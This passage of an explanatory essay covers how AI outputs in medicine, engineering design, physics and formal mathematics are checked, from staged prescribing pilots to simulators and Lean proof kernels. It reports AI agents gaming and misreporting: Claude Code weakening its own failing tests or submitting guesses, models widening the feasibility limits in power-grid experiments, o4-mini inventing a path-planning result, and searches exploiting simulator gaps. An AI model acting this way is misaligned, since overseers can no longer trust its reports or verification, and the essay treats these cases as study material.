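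Even the 1 percent limit holds only if the clinic's patients resemble a random draw from the simulated cases. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues chose those cases to cover the protocol and made about a third of them deliberately difficult. This is sensible for finding faults, but real patients will have a different mix of results. Four ranges each for haemoglobin, transferrin saturation and ferritin make 64 combinations, so 300 cases provide only about five per combination, and fewer once the direction and speed of change are included. Running the same cases again would add little, because the system is designed to give the same answer every time.

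### What the model adds to a lookup table

A conventional program could apply the same rules with a few if-statements. A tester could then check every combination of ranges, and the values on each side of every threshold, instead of estimating a failure rate from a sample. Writing out the whole table would also have exposed the missing rules.

Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that a classical rule program could perform the same task. They argue that a language model can also explain its recommendations, ask for missing information in ordinary language, write records for auditors, and extend to other treatments without being completely reprogrammed. These advantages are small in AnemiaCare HD. Its inputs are five numbers and a direction, a form can ask for missing values, and a program can print a prepared explanation next to each rule. A new treatment would need new rules and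 new tests with either approach.

Following a protocol also doesn't guarantee that patients get better. The Anemia Control Model, an older machine-learning system that predicts how patients will respond to treatment, is used at dialysis clinics in several countries. According to Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues, studies have linked it to better haemoglobin control and fewer hospital stays. They have no such evidence for AnemiaCare HD, but suggest it could serve as a safety layer for a predictive system.

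### Extracting facts and applying rules

A language model is more useful when the facts are scattered through free text. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to read ambulance records of children whose hearts had stopped. The system, SAFE-AI, looks for errors in the use of epinephrine (adrenaline). The recommended dose is 0.01 mg per kilogram. A dose at least twice that is a mild overdose, and one at least ten times that is severe. A first dose is severely late if it comes at least ten minutes after both the ambulance's arrival and the start of the cardiac arrest.

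Clinicians first drew up a diagram of the facts needed to identify each error. To detect an overdose, for example, the software needs the child's weight and the doses given. GPT-5.4 mini extracts these facts from the record, and a Python program applies the thresholds. A language model wrote the program in advance, experts checked and corrected it, and it stayed the same for every record. The experts also had to allow for rounding, since a computer may store a dose exactly at the threshold as slightly below it.

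Trujillo and colleagues compared SAFE-AI with the same model making the whole decision, either from a single prompt or by working through the clinicians' diagram. Clinicians reviewed 300 records to provide the correct answers.

| | Single prompt | With the diagram | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overdoses** | | | |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 72% | 67% | 85% |
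| Share of overdoses found | 90% | 76% | 79% |
| **Delays** | | | |
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 66% | 75% | 69% |
| Share of delays found | 98% | 67% | 98% |

SAFE-AI raised fewer false alarms about overdoses than the single prompt but missed twice as many real overdoses. A hospital that wants a first screening before human review might therefore prefer the single prompt. The two performed almost equally on delays. The model generally did worse when it followed the diagram without programmed rules than when it used a single prompt, so the benefit of SAFE-AI does not come from the diagram alone.

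These figures conflict with others in the same paper. The abstract reports that SAFE-AI's accuracy was 97.9 percent for overdoses and 91.6 percent for delays. In a separate comparison, SAFE-AI was correct on 40 overdose cases that the single prompt got wrong, and the reverse never happened. That can't be true if the single prompt found 90 percent of overdoses and SAFE-AI found 79 percent. The study therefore gives little reliable evidence of how much accuracy the method adds.

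People can check the extracted facts and the programmed rules separately, an advantage that doesn't depend on these numbers. Extraction failed in 22 of the 300 records, for example because a value was missing or in an unexpected format, and in 6 others the model invented or miscounted doses. The programmed logic was wrong in 6 records despite correct facts. In another 5, it flagged a late dose that was acceptable because the child had already received many doses on time. Experts can correct a rule once for all future records, but extraction errors may differ each time.

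A correct rule can also miss an error if the model extracts a fact incorrectly. For example, a child who weighs 22 pounds (10 kg) might receive 0.2 mg of epinephrine, twice the recommended 0.1 mg. If the model extracts the weight as 22 kg, the program calculates a recommended dose of 0.22 mg and reports no overdose. SAFE-AI processes a record in under a minute, while a specialist takes more than ten, so using it could give specialists time to check the extracted weights and doses in doubtful cases.

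### Approval in stages

Utah is testing an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne drugs itself, in a programme with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The app may choose only from a short list of drugs applied to the skin. Any other drug requires a clinician (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The list rules out the most dangerous mistakes, such as prescribing isotretinoin tablets, which can cause severe birth defects, but it can't ensure that a permitted drug suits a particular patient.

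Adults with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's plan for human review:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
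|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription in advance | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every referral and side effect | – |

The app can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians in 95 percent of cases, causes no serious adverse events, and receives the state's written approval. The pilot began on October 5, 2026, so stage 3 can't start before late December.

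Meeting the targets would provide only modest statistical evidence of safety. Seeing no serious events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, and seeing none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 percent. The company also reports running more than 10,000 test cases before the launch, but these can't show how real patients respond to treatment. Acne is a reasonable place to start because a mistake with a skin cream seldom does lasting harm.

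Utah's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and is explicitly not an endorsement. The company must follow its approved safety protocol, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

In an earlier Utah pilot, which doctors strongly opposed, software from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes since January 2026. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar plan, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme. Eleven of the board's 14 members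 signed the letter recommending suspension, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state included board members in developing the acne pilot.

Sampling in stage 3 will find common errors much more easily than rare ones. If an error causes no side effect or referral, a 10 percent random sample has a 10 percent chance of including a given affected patient. The chance of including at least one of $k$ affected patients is $1-0.9^k$, which is 41 percent for five patients and does not reach 90 percent until there are 22.

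## Engineering designs and physical models

A dosing protocol prescribes one action for each set of test results, but many different designs can usually meet an engineering specification. An evaluator therefore can't compare a design with a single correct answer, but can run it in a simulator, which calculates how the design would behave, and check whether it meets each requirement.

### Simulation instead of an answer key

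*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) tested language models this way on EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields. One task asks for a controller that keeps a chemical tank at a target temperature. When the target changes, the temperature may overshoot by at most 10 percent and must settle within 150 seconds. Infinitely many controllers can meet these limits, so the software simulates the tank with the model's controller and measures the overshoot and settling time. Other tasks use circuit simulators or finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how they deform under load.

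Each task has a reference design that meets every requirement, so a solution exists. A model's design can earn partial credit on a 100-point scale, but it passes only if it meets every requirement. The table gives pass rates, averaged over three attempts, for three models from spring 2025.

| Field | Tasks | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
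| Signal processing | 18 | 41.2% | 33.3% | 12.8% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Structures | 13 | 38.5% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| Control systems | 18 | 35.2% | 24.1% | 33.3% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 9.5% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 23.8% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 20.5% | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 101 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 29.5% |

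No model did better than o3 overall. Its average score was 49 out of 100, so many of its failed designs met some of the requirements. The results for individual fields are rough because some fields have only five tasks.

None of the twelve models and settings tested ever passed an analog circuit task. One of these tasks calls for an amplifier with about twenty transistors and gives a five-transistor circuit to show the output format. The models often returned circuits with fewer than ten, apparently because they followed the example too closely. They also left out a required setting for each transistor, so their circuits would have failed the automatic check even if the designs had been good.

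### A processor that ignores what it has just loaded

One digital hardware task concerns the SLC-3, a simple teaching processor. The model must specify which control signals are on during each instruction and which states the processor passes through. The task states several rules that allow no exceptions:

- The LDR instruction, which loads a value from memory, must set the signal `ld_cc` to 1.
- Only one component at a time may put data on the shared bus.
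- Every instruction must end by returning to state 18, where the processor starts to fetch the next instruction.

When `ld_cc` is 1, the processor updates its condition codes, which record whether the latest value was negative, zero or positive. A branch instruction then uses these codes to determine whether to jump to another part of the program.

For LDR, o4-mini set `ld_cc` to 0, so the design failed. If a program calculated 5, then loaded a 0 from memory and had to jump if the loaded value was zero, the condition codes on o4-mini's processor would still be those for the 5. The program would continue without jumping or showing an error message. The model also skipped states that the memory instructions need, and some of its instructions never returned to state 18.

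Guo and colleagues sorted the errors in failed designs into five types and a small remainder.

| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Lacking engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Reusing a familiar solution that does not fit | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Inventing facts or results | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Calculating wrongly | 6.2% | 7.0% |
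| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The table shows shares of all errors, not of all failed designs, because a design could have several types of error and the shares add up to 100 percent. The share of failed designs that broke a stated constraint must be at least as high as the table shows. The types also overlap. For example, a model that lacks knowledge of how a processor reads memory will probably produce a design that breaks the rules for memory access.

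Some of the made-up answers came from tasks that require software. In one, o4-mini had to run a path-planning algorithm for a vehicle on a map with obstacles. Instead, it ignored the obstacles, gave the straight-line distance of 49.96, and estimated its error at 0.05.

### Proposing, simulating and revising

Engineers seldom get a design right at the first attempt, and a model can also improve its design if it sees the simulator's results. Suppose a wall holds one end of a steel beam, and a load spreads evenly along the beam. The free end may sink by at most 2 mm. For a beam of length $L$, width $b$ and height $h$ under a total load $F$, the free end sinks by

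$$\delta=\frac{3FL^3}{2Ebh^3}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of steel. A model proposes a height of 10 mm, and the simulator reports 3.0 mm. Because the movement falls with the cube of the height, the beam needs to be about 1.145 times as high. The model tries 11.5 mm, the simulator reports 1.97 mm, and the design passes.

Guo and colleagues gave four models up to ten rounds of this kind on 71 of the tasks. After each round, the model saw its design, score, measurements and log. o3's pass rate rose from slightly below the 34 percent in the table to almost 60 percent, but the models still failed the analog circuits. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone, since five attempts without feedback also helped the models in Vasileva's test. The feedback also came from the same checks that determined whether a design passed, so different checks might have found faults in some of the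 passing designs.

This kind of work is still hard for newer models. *Frontier-Eng* (April 2026) has 47 tasks in which a model revises a design under hard limits and with a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5.4 was the most robust of eight models, but the tasks were difficult for all of them. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same benchmark, awarding 1 point for a gold medal, 0.67 for silver and 0.33 for bronze. On 23 tasks, it earned 39 percent of the possible points. An automatic search for better software around the model raised this to 47 percent, though each figure comes from a single search.

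These scores also depend on quality, so a low one doesn't necessarily mean that a design broke a rule. Yu and colleagues describe a coding task in which an agent had to route nine light-carrying channels across a chip. The agent found a layout that passed every feasibility check, then stopped, although the score depended on the route's cost. Two software changes intended to make the agent keep improving its solution did not fix the problem. *EngiWorld* (2026) separates feasibility from quality by scoring quality only after a design has passed the feasibility checks.

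### What a simulator leaves out

Repeating the loop can only correct faults that the simulator measures. It can't reveal a missing requirement, just as a solver can't add back the union agreement that a model left out of the warehouse equations. The beam above passed a test of how far it bends under a steady load, but that test doesn't check whether the steel cracks after a million load cycles or whether a workshop can make the beam. One EngDesign task similarly requires only that an L-shaped steel beam move by less than 0.1 mm in a static simulation.

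A design can also fail under conditions nobody simulated. If the whole load moves to the free end of the beam, that end sinks 8/3 times as far, or about 5.3 mm, well over the limit. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested agents on 101 tasks in Simulink, a widely used simulation program, and concluded that agents need feedback from several operating conditions. Some EngDesign tasks provide this. For example, the twenty-transistor amplifier has to work across a range of input voltages, which the test covers in 25-millivolt steps.

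A search can even exploit the simulator's simplifications. Suppose the score also rewards a lighter beam. The bending depends on $bh^3$, while the weight depends on $bh$. Doubling the height and dividing the width by eight leaves the bending unchanged and cuts the weight to a quarter. Repeating the change cuts the weight to a sixteenth of the original. The beam becomes a tall, thin blade that would twist and buckle sideways under the load, but a simple static simulation does not calculate buckling. This can happen without the model intending any deception, because a search that follows the score will move towards such designs.

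An engineer can reduce this risk by limiting the beam's proportions, or by checking the final design in a more detailed simulator that the search did not use. One EngDesign task includes a similar check, in which the model designs a controller for a levitating magnet from simplified equations and then has to examine its stability with the full equations.

### One model in two agent systems

A model's own tests can have the same gaps as a simulator, and the model can change those tests. JuliaHub's *The Best AI Models Fail at Physics* (September 2026) compares two agent systems, Claude Code and the Dyad Agent, which both ran Claude Opus 4.8 with the same libraries and documentation. JuliaHub sells the Dyad Agent, and it also chose the problems and did the grading.

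The agents had to build simulation models for four physical problems. In one, a convenient assumption that a property stays constant breaks a conservation law. Another forbids that shortcut, so the agent has to derive how the density changes. The hardest concerns a charged particle near the speed of light, whose starting state must satisfy an exact relativistic equation. One such equation links energy $E$, momentum $p$ and mass $m$:

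$$E^2=(pc)^2+(mc^2)^2$$

If a particle's $mc^2$ is 3 units and its $pc$ is 4, its total energy must be 5. The formula for slow particles would give about 5.67, and a simulation that starts from that value can run without an error message and still be wrong throughout.

A program ran each finished model and compared its results with a hidden reference. On a scale from zero to one, the Dyad Agent's difficulty-weighted score was 0.899 and Claude Code's was 0.533. This difference of 0.366 is more than twice that in an earlier JuliaHub study, where the best and worst of four models, all run in the same agent system, differed by 0.162.

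The article reports twelve trials per problem for each system, but its results make sense only if each system had three trials per problem, or twelve in total.

| Problem | Dyad Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Constant property | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Repairing and simplifying a model | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Density law | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Relativistic particle | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

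The difference therefore comes from four runs. If the two systems were equally good on each problem, one or the other would lead by this much about 8 percent of the time. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few trials and an interested party was in charge of them.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, found a much smaller effect with the same model. They changed only the software around Claude Opus 4.8, which raised its score by 4.9 points out of 100 on 61 EngDesign tasks that they had also used to select the changes. The score rose by 4.3 points on Frontier-Eng, which they had not used to select the changes. However, they were improving one system, while JuliaHub compared a specialised system with a general one.

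JuliaHub's explanation for its score is that Claude Code tended to weaken the test or submit a guess when a test it had written itself failed. When the agent had to satisfy a physical law that it could not edit, the same model got the physics right. This fits the power-grid experiments, in which some models could widen the limits that determined whether their plans were feasible. With any agent system, developers can keep the tests where the agent cannot change them.

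### Correct physics answers marked as wrong

Low scores can also come from faulty tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a preprint led by Yale researchers. The model answered 502 questions from four physics tests, and the original graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics doctoral students then reviewed those 250 questions along with the reference answers and the model's responses.

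They attributed 143 rejections to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading and 12 to errors by the model. One question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave neither a distance nor any timing data. For another question, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$, and the grading program gave it no credit because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt6P/18$, an equivalent expression.

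Two students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on how to classify 56, which went to a third reviewer. They also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. But only 22 of the disagreements concerned a possible error by the model. Even if all 22 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 rejections.

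The model still makes mistakes. On two of the tests, it had up to five attempts at each question, and reviewers checked only the questions it failed every time, so the review left out many occasional mistakes. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, its average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the researchers removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in the run used for the review, so the new score depends on whether the reviewers were right to remove them. Even with those questions removed, about a fifth of its answers were wrong. In one persistent error, the model treated the landing points of an exploding projectile's fragments as if the fragments had all landed at the same moment.

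### When the simulator does the grading

A simulator avoids many of these grading errors because it tests what a design does, not how the model writes it. Both expressions for the rope tension would give the same force in a simulation. But some EngDesign tasks also ask for particular numbers or formulas, and an equivalent answer can again be marked wrong. Guo and colleagues fault o4-mini for dividing the numerator and denominator of a controller's formula by 3.3166, which they believe changes the strength of the controller. The strength stays the same because dividing both by the same number doesn't change the formula's value.

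Faulty questions are harder to avoid, as the possible flaws in ConstraintBench also suggest. Another EngDesign task is to design a small robot that can reach 3 metres per second, climb a 10-degree slope and drive for 30 minutes on one charge. The motor supplies up to 0.3 newton metres of torque (turning force) at 4,000 revolutions per minute. o4-mini chose a mass of 15 kg, wheels 15 cm across, a gear ratio of 8 and a 10 watt-hour battery. Guo and colleagues report that this design could not meet all the requirements, but do not say which one it missed.

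| Requirement | Needed | o4-mini's design |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 3.0 m/s | 3.9 m/s |
| Torque at the wheels on the slope | 2.1 newton metres | 2.4 newton metres |
| Energy for 30 minutes | under 4 watt-hours | 10 watt-hours |

By this calculation, the design meets all three. Guo and colleagues point out mistakes in the model's slope calculation, such as adding air resistance, but these only made the model overestimate the force needed. The evaluation may have contained an assumption that the task did not state. For example, the task gives the motor's efficiency as 80 percent. If the evaluator also reduced the torque by a fifth, only 1.9 newton metres would remain, and the robot could not climb the slope.

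The Yale result therefore applies to simulator-graded tests too, though probably less strongly. The reference designs show that every task has a solution, but not that the evaluation accepts every good design. Nobody has audited EngDesign in the same way, so it is unclear how much its pass rates understate the models' ability. Simulation also relies on approximations, unlike exact proof checking, so one simulator can pass a borderline design that another fails.

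Simulators can also make the opposite mistake and accept a bad design, as with the thin blade. The physics audit can't show how often graders do this. On the four tests above, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers. On two others, they reviewed questions regardless of whether the model had originally passed, but had no record of the original verdict on each answer. In engineering, accepting a bad design is usually more dangerous than rejecting a good one, because a rejection gives an engineer a reason to look at the log, while an accepted design may be built without further checks.

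## Machine-checked mathematical proofs

A program can check a mathematical proof exactly, whereas a simulator only approximates how a design will behave. In 2026, language models wrote one proof of 13 million lines and another of 43 million, and a checker confirmed every step of both. The models still picked each token by probability and made mistakes, but the checker rejected any attempt that contained one.

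### A proof as a program

A formal proof is one in which every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Lean is the most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

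Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces a value of that type. This complete example has two lines:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. The name `h` refers to a given proof of "P and Q", a pair containing a proof of P (`h.1`) and a proof of Q (`h.2`). The second line is the proof, which pairs the same two parts in the opposite order.

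Lean only has to compare types to check this proof. The theorem requires a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and the second line supplies them in that order. The kernel, a small program that applies only the basic rules of logic, makes the final decision. People and models usually write longer proofs with tactics, which are commands that search for missing steps. Each tactic has to produce a complete proof in the basic language, and the kernel checks that proof too, so a faulty tactic can waste time but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

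### Writing, reading the error and trying again

Suppose a model is proving `Q ∧ P` from `h : P ∧ Q` and writes `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead of `⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. Lean marks `h.1` and reports that it proves `P` where a proof of `Q` is required. The software around the model passes this message back, and the model writes a new version.

Lean's message also narrows down where the error is. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) shows the first 14 lines of an attempt to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. Lean has underlined one expression in the last line, which is meant to show that a fraction's numerator and denominator have no common factor.

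AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof while a separate checker verifies every step. It has solved some open research problems in about 24 hours without human help, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

A proof checker's rejection shows only that one attempt failed, not that the statement is false. If the statement is false, the model can keep trying to prove it until someone stops it or it proves the negation.

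### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent, a model that proves a theorem in 1 percent of attempts has a 50 percent chance of at least one proof after 69 attempts, 95 percent after 300 and 99 percent after 459. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read about a hundred attempts to find a correct proof. Real attempts are not fully independent. In Vasileva's test of instruction-following, five attempts raised the success rate by less than half as much as independence would predict.

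Checking also makes very long outputs possible. A model that never checked its work could make only about one error per 19 million lines if it were to have an even chance of writing 13 million lines correctly. A model that checks each part and retries the ones that fail can succeed with a much higher error rate. Suppose a proof has ten parts and the model gets each one right half the time. If it writes the whole proof before checking it, it needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 parts. If Lean checks each part as soon as it is written, the model needs an average of two attempts per part, so it writes only 20 parts.

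### When the checker makes mistakes

These gains depend on a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the checker accepts every correct output but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.01$, 10,000 attempts contain 100 correct outputs and 9,900 wrong ones. A perfect checker ($f=0$) accepts only the 100 correct outputs. With $f=0.01$, the checker also accepts 99 wrong ones, which make up 49.7 percent of the 199 accepted outputs.

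| Success rate per attempt | Accepted outputs that are wrong, f = 0 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0% | 49.7% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 90.9% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, keeping wrong answers to 1 percent of accepted outputs requires a checker that accepts only about one wrong output in 10,000. More attempts do not help, because they add right and wrong outputs in the same proportion.

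Many checkers are much less reliable than proof checkers. When Harada and colleagues tested models on ten instructions at once, a language model judge passed about three times as many answers as a program did. If the program was right, the judge accepted at least 56 percent of the bad answers. If only 1 percent of a model's outputs were correct, about 98 percent of the outputs accepted by such a judge would be wrong. A simulator can also accept bad designs, and a search guided by the simulator's scores may learn to produce those designs.

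### How far to trust the kernel

Lean's kernel comes close to $f=0$, but it is software and has had bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, De Moura (2026), links to two reports on such bugs from August 2026 and warns that AI agents are very effective at finding them. He recommends rechecking proofs with other kernels. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a single command that runs them all.

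One of these, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory the proof relies on is consistent and the program runs as written. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

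Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof, unless somebody asked it to. Some people had feared that agents would do this. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that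 dozens of agents took part and describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem, checked the code. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores. The proof passed, though compiling it on that machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

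*FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, says that the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adds almost nothing to what mathematicians knew about the theorem, which nearly all number theorists already considered proved. According to the post, the proof matters because it shows that AI can now translate thousands of pages of difficult mathematics into a form that a computer can check.

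### A classification with errors in its published proof

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

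Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate this proof into Lean in 24 days. The agents found many errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, faulty tables and missing conditions. There were also 34 notable departures from the published record, roughly one for every fifteen articles.

The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification of finite simple groups. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. A Chinese news article from Huxiu, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces the error to a claim in a 1986 proof that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom's proof takes a different route, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present in *The Classification of Finite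 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The work also produced a new theorem.

Human experts had relied on the faulty argument for decades, so a checked AI proof should be compared with a literature that also contains mistakes. In this case, the mistakes did not make the final theorem false.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems. The next day, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

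About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument. Still, the withdrawals are weak evidence that the checked manuscripts are more reliable, because a single error led to all three, and a randomly chosen manuscript had about a 55 percent chance of lacking Lean code.

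Lean code also doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked a paper's main result. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard expects the code to pass further tests, but wrote in November that nobody had yet run them systematically.

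### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Similarly, a solver can return the best answer to an optimisation problem that was stated wrongly.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$,

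$$a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean if it is stated for all natural numbers, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it. Anthropic's version, which Asher quotes in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), also requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be greater than 0.

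A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because it does have a proof. Suppose somebody tries to correct the example by adding a condition on `a`, but reverses the inequality sign:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so the condition is never met, and any conclusion follows from an impossible condition. The second line is therefore a complete proof, and the kernel correctly accepts it, but proving this theorem establishes nothing about Fermat's problem.

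A model that translates problems into formal statements itself can prove the wrong theorem, even when the kernel checks every proof correctly. Suppose it mistranslates a hard problem into a trivial one in 1 percent of attempts and always proves the trivial version. If it proves the real theorem in 1 percent of its other attempts, about half of its accepted proofs will be of the wrong theorem.

### Which definitions matter

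Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to read in Lean because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read because its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

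A proof that passes the checker is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions but not others. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true and the proof would still pass.

Definitions that appear only inside a proof are less of a concern. Asher used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers it follows, and found several differences. For example, the papers define a modular elliptic curve (a type of curve central to Wiles's argument) by its geometric properties, while the Lean code uses a condition on sequences of numbers. None of the differences revealed a mathematical error. They can't undermine the final theorem, because its statement doesn't mention elliptic curves and the kernel has checked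 its proof.

Differences between a Lean proof and the written proof matter to someone who wants to know whether the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to its written proof. A model that only has to produce code that Lean accepts can replace a faulty written step with a different, correct one. The Lean code would then prove the theorem without confirming the written argument.

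Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. An expert can still check a particular translation, because this result concerns the general case.

### Guarding the statement

The simplest protection is for someone who knows both Lean and the subject to read the statement and every definition it uses. There is less to read when the statement uses definitions from Mathlib, because human experts have already checked them.

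Mathematicians can also settle on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof, so that a model can't change it to make the problem easier. Buzzard ran Anthropic's code through comparator, a tool that checks that a finished proof matches a trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms. Without the axiom check, an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom. A finished proof also must not contain `sorry`, a Lean keyword that leaves a gap in a proof.

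A team can test a definition by proving known facts about the object it defines. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, gave a group with the wrong number of elements, the team would know the definition contained a mistake. Passing such tests makes a definition more credible but does not prove it is right.

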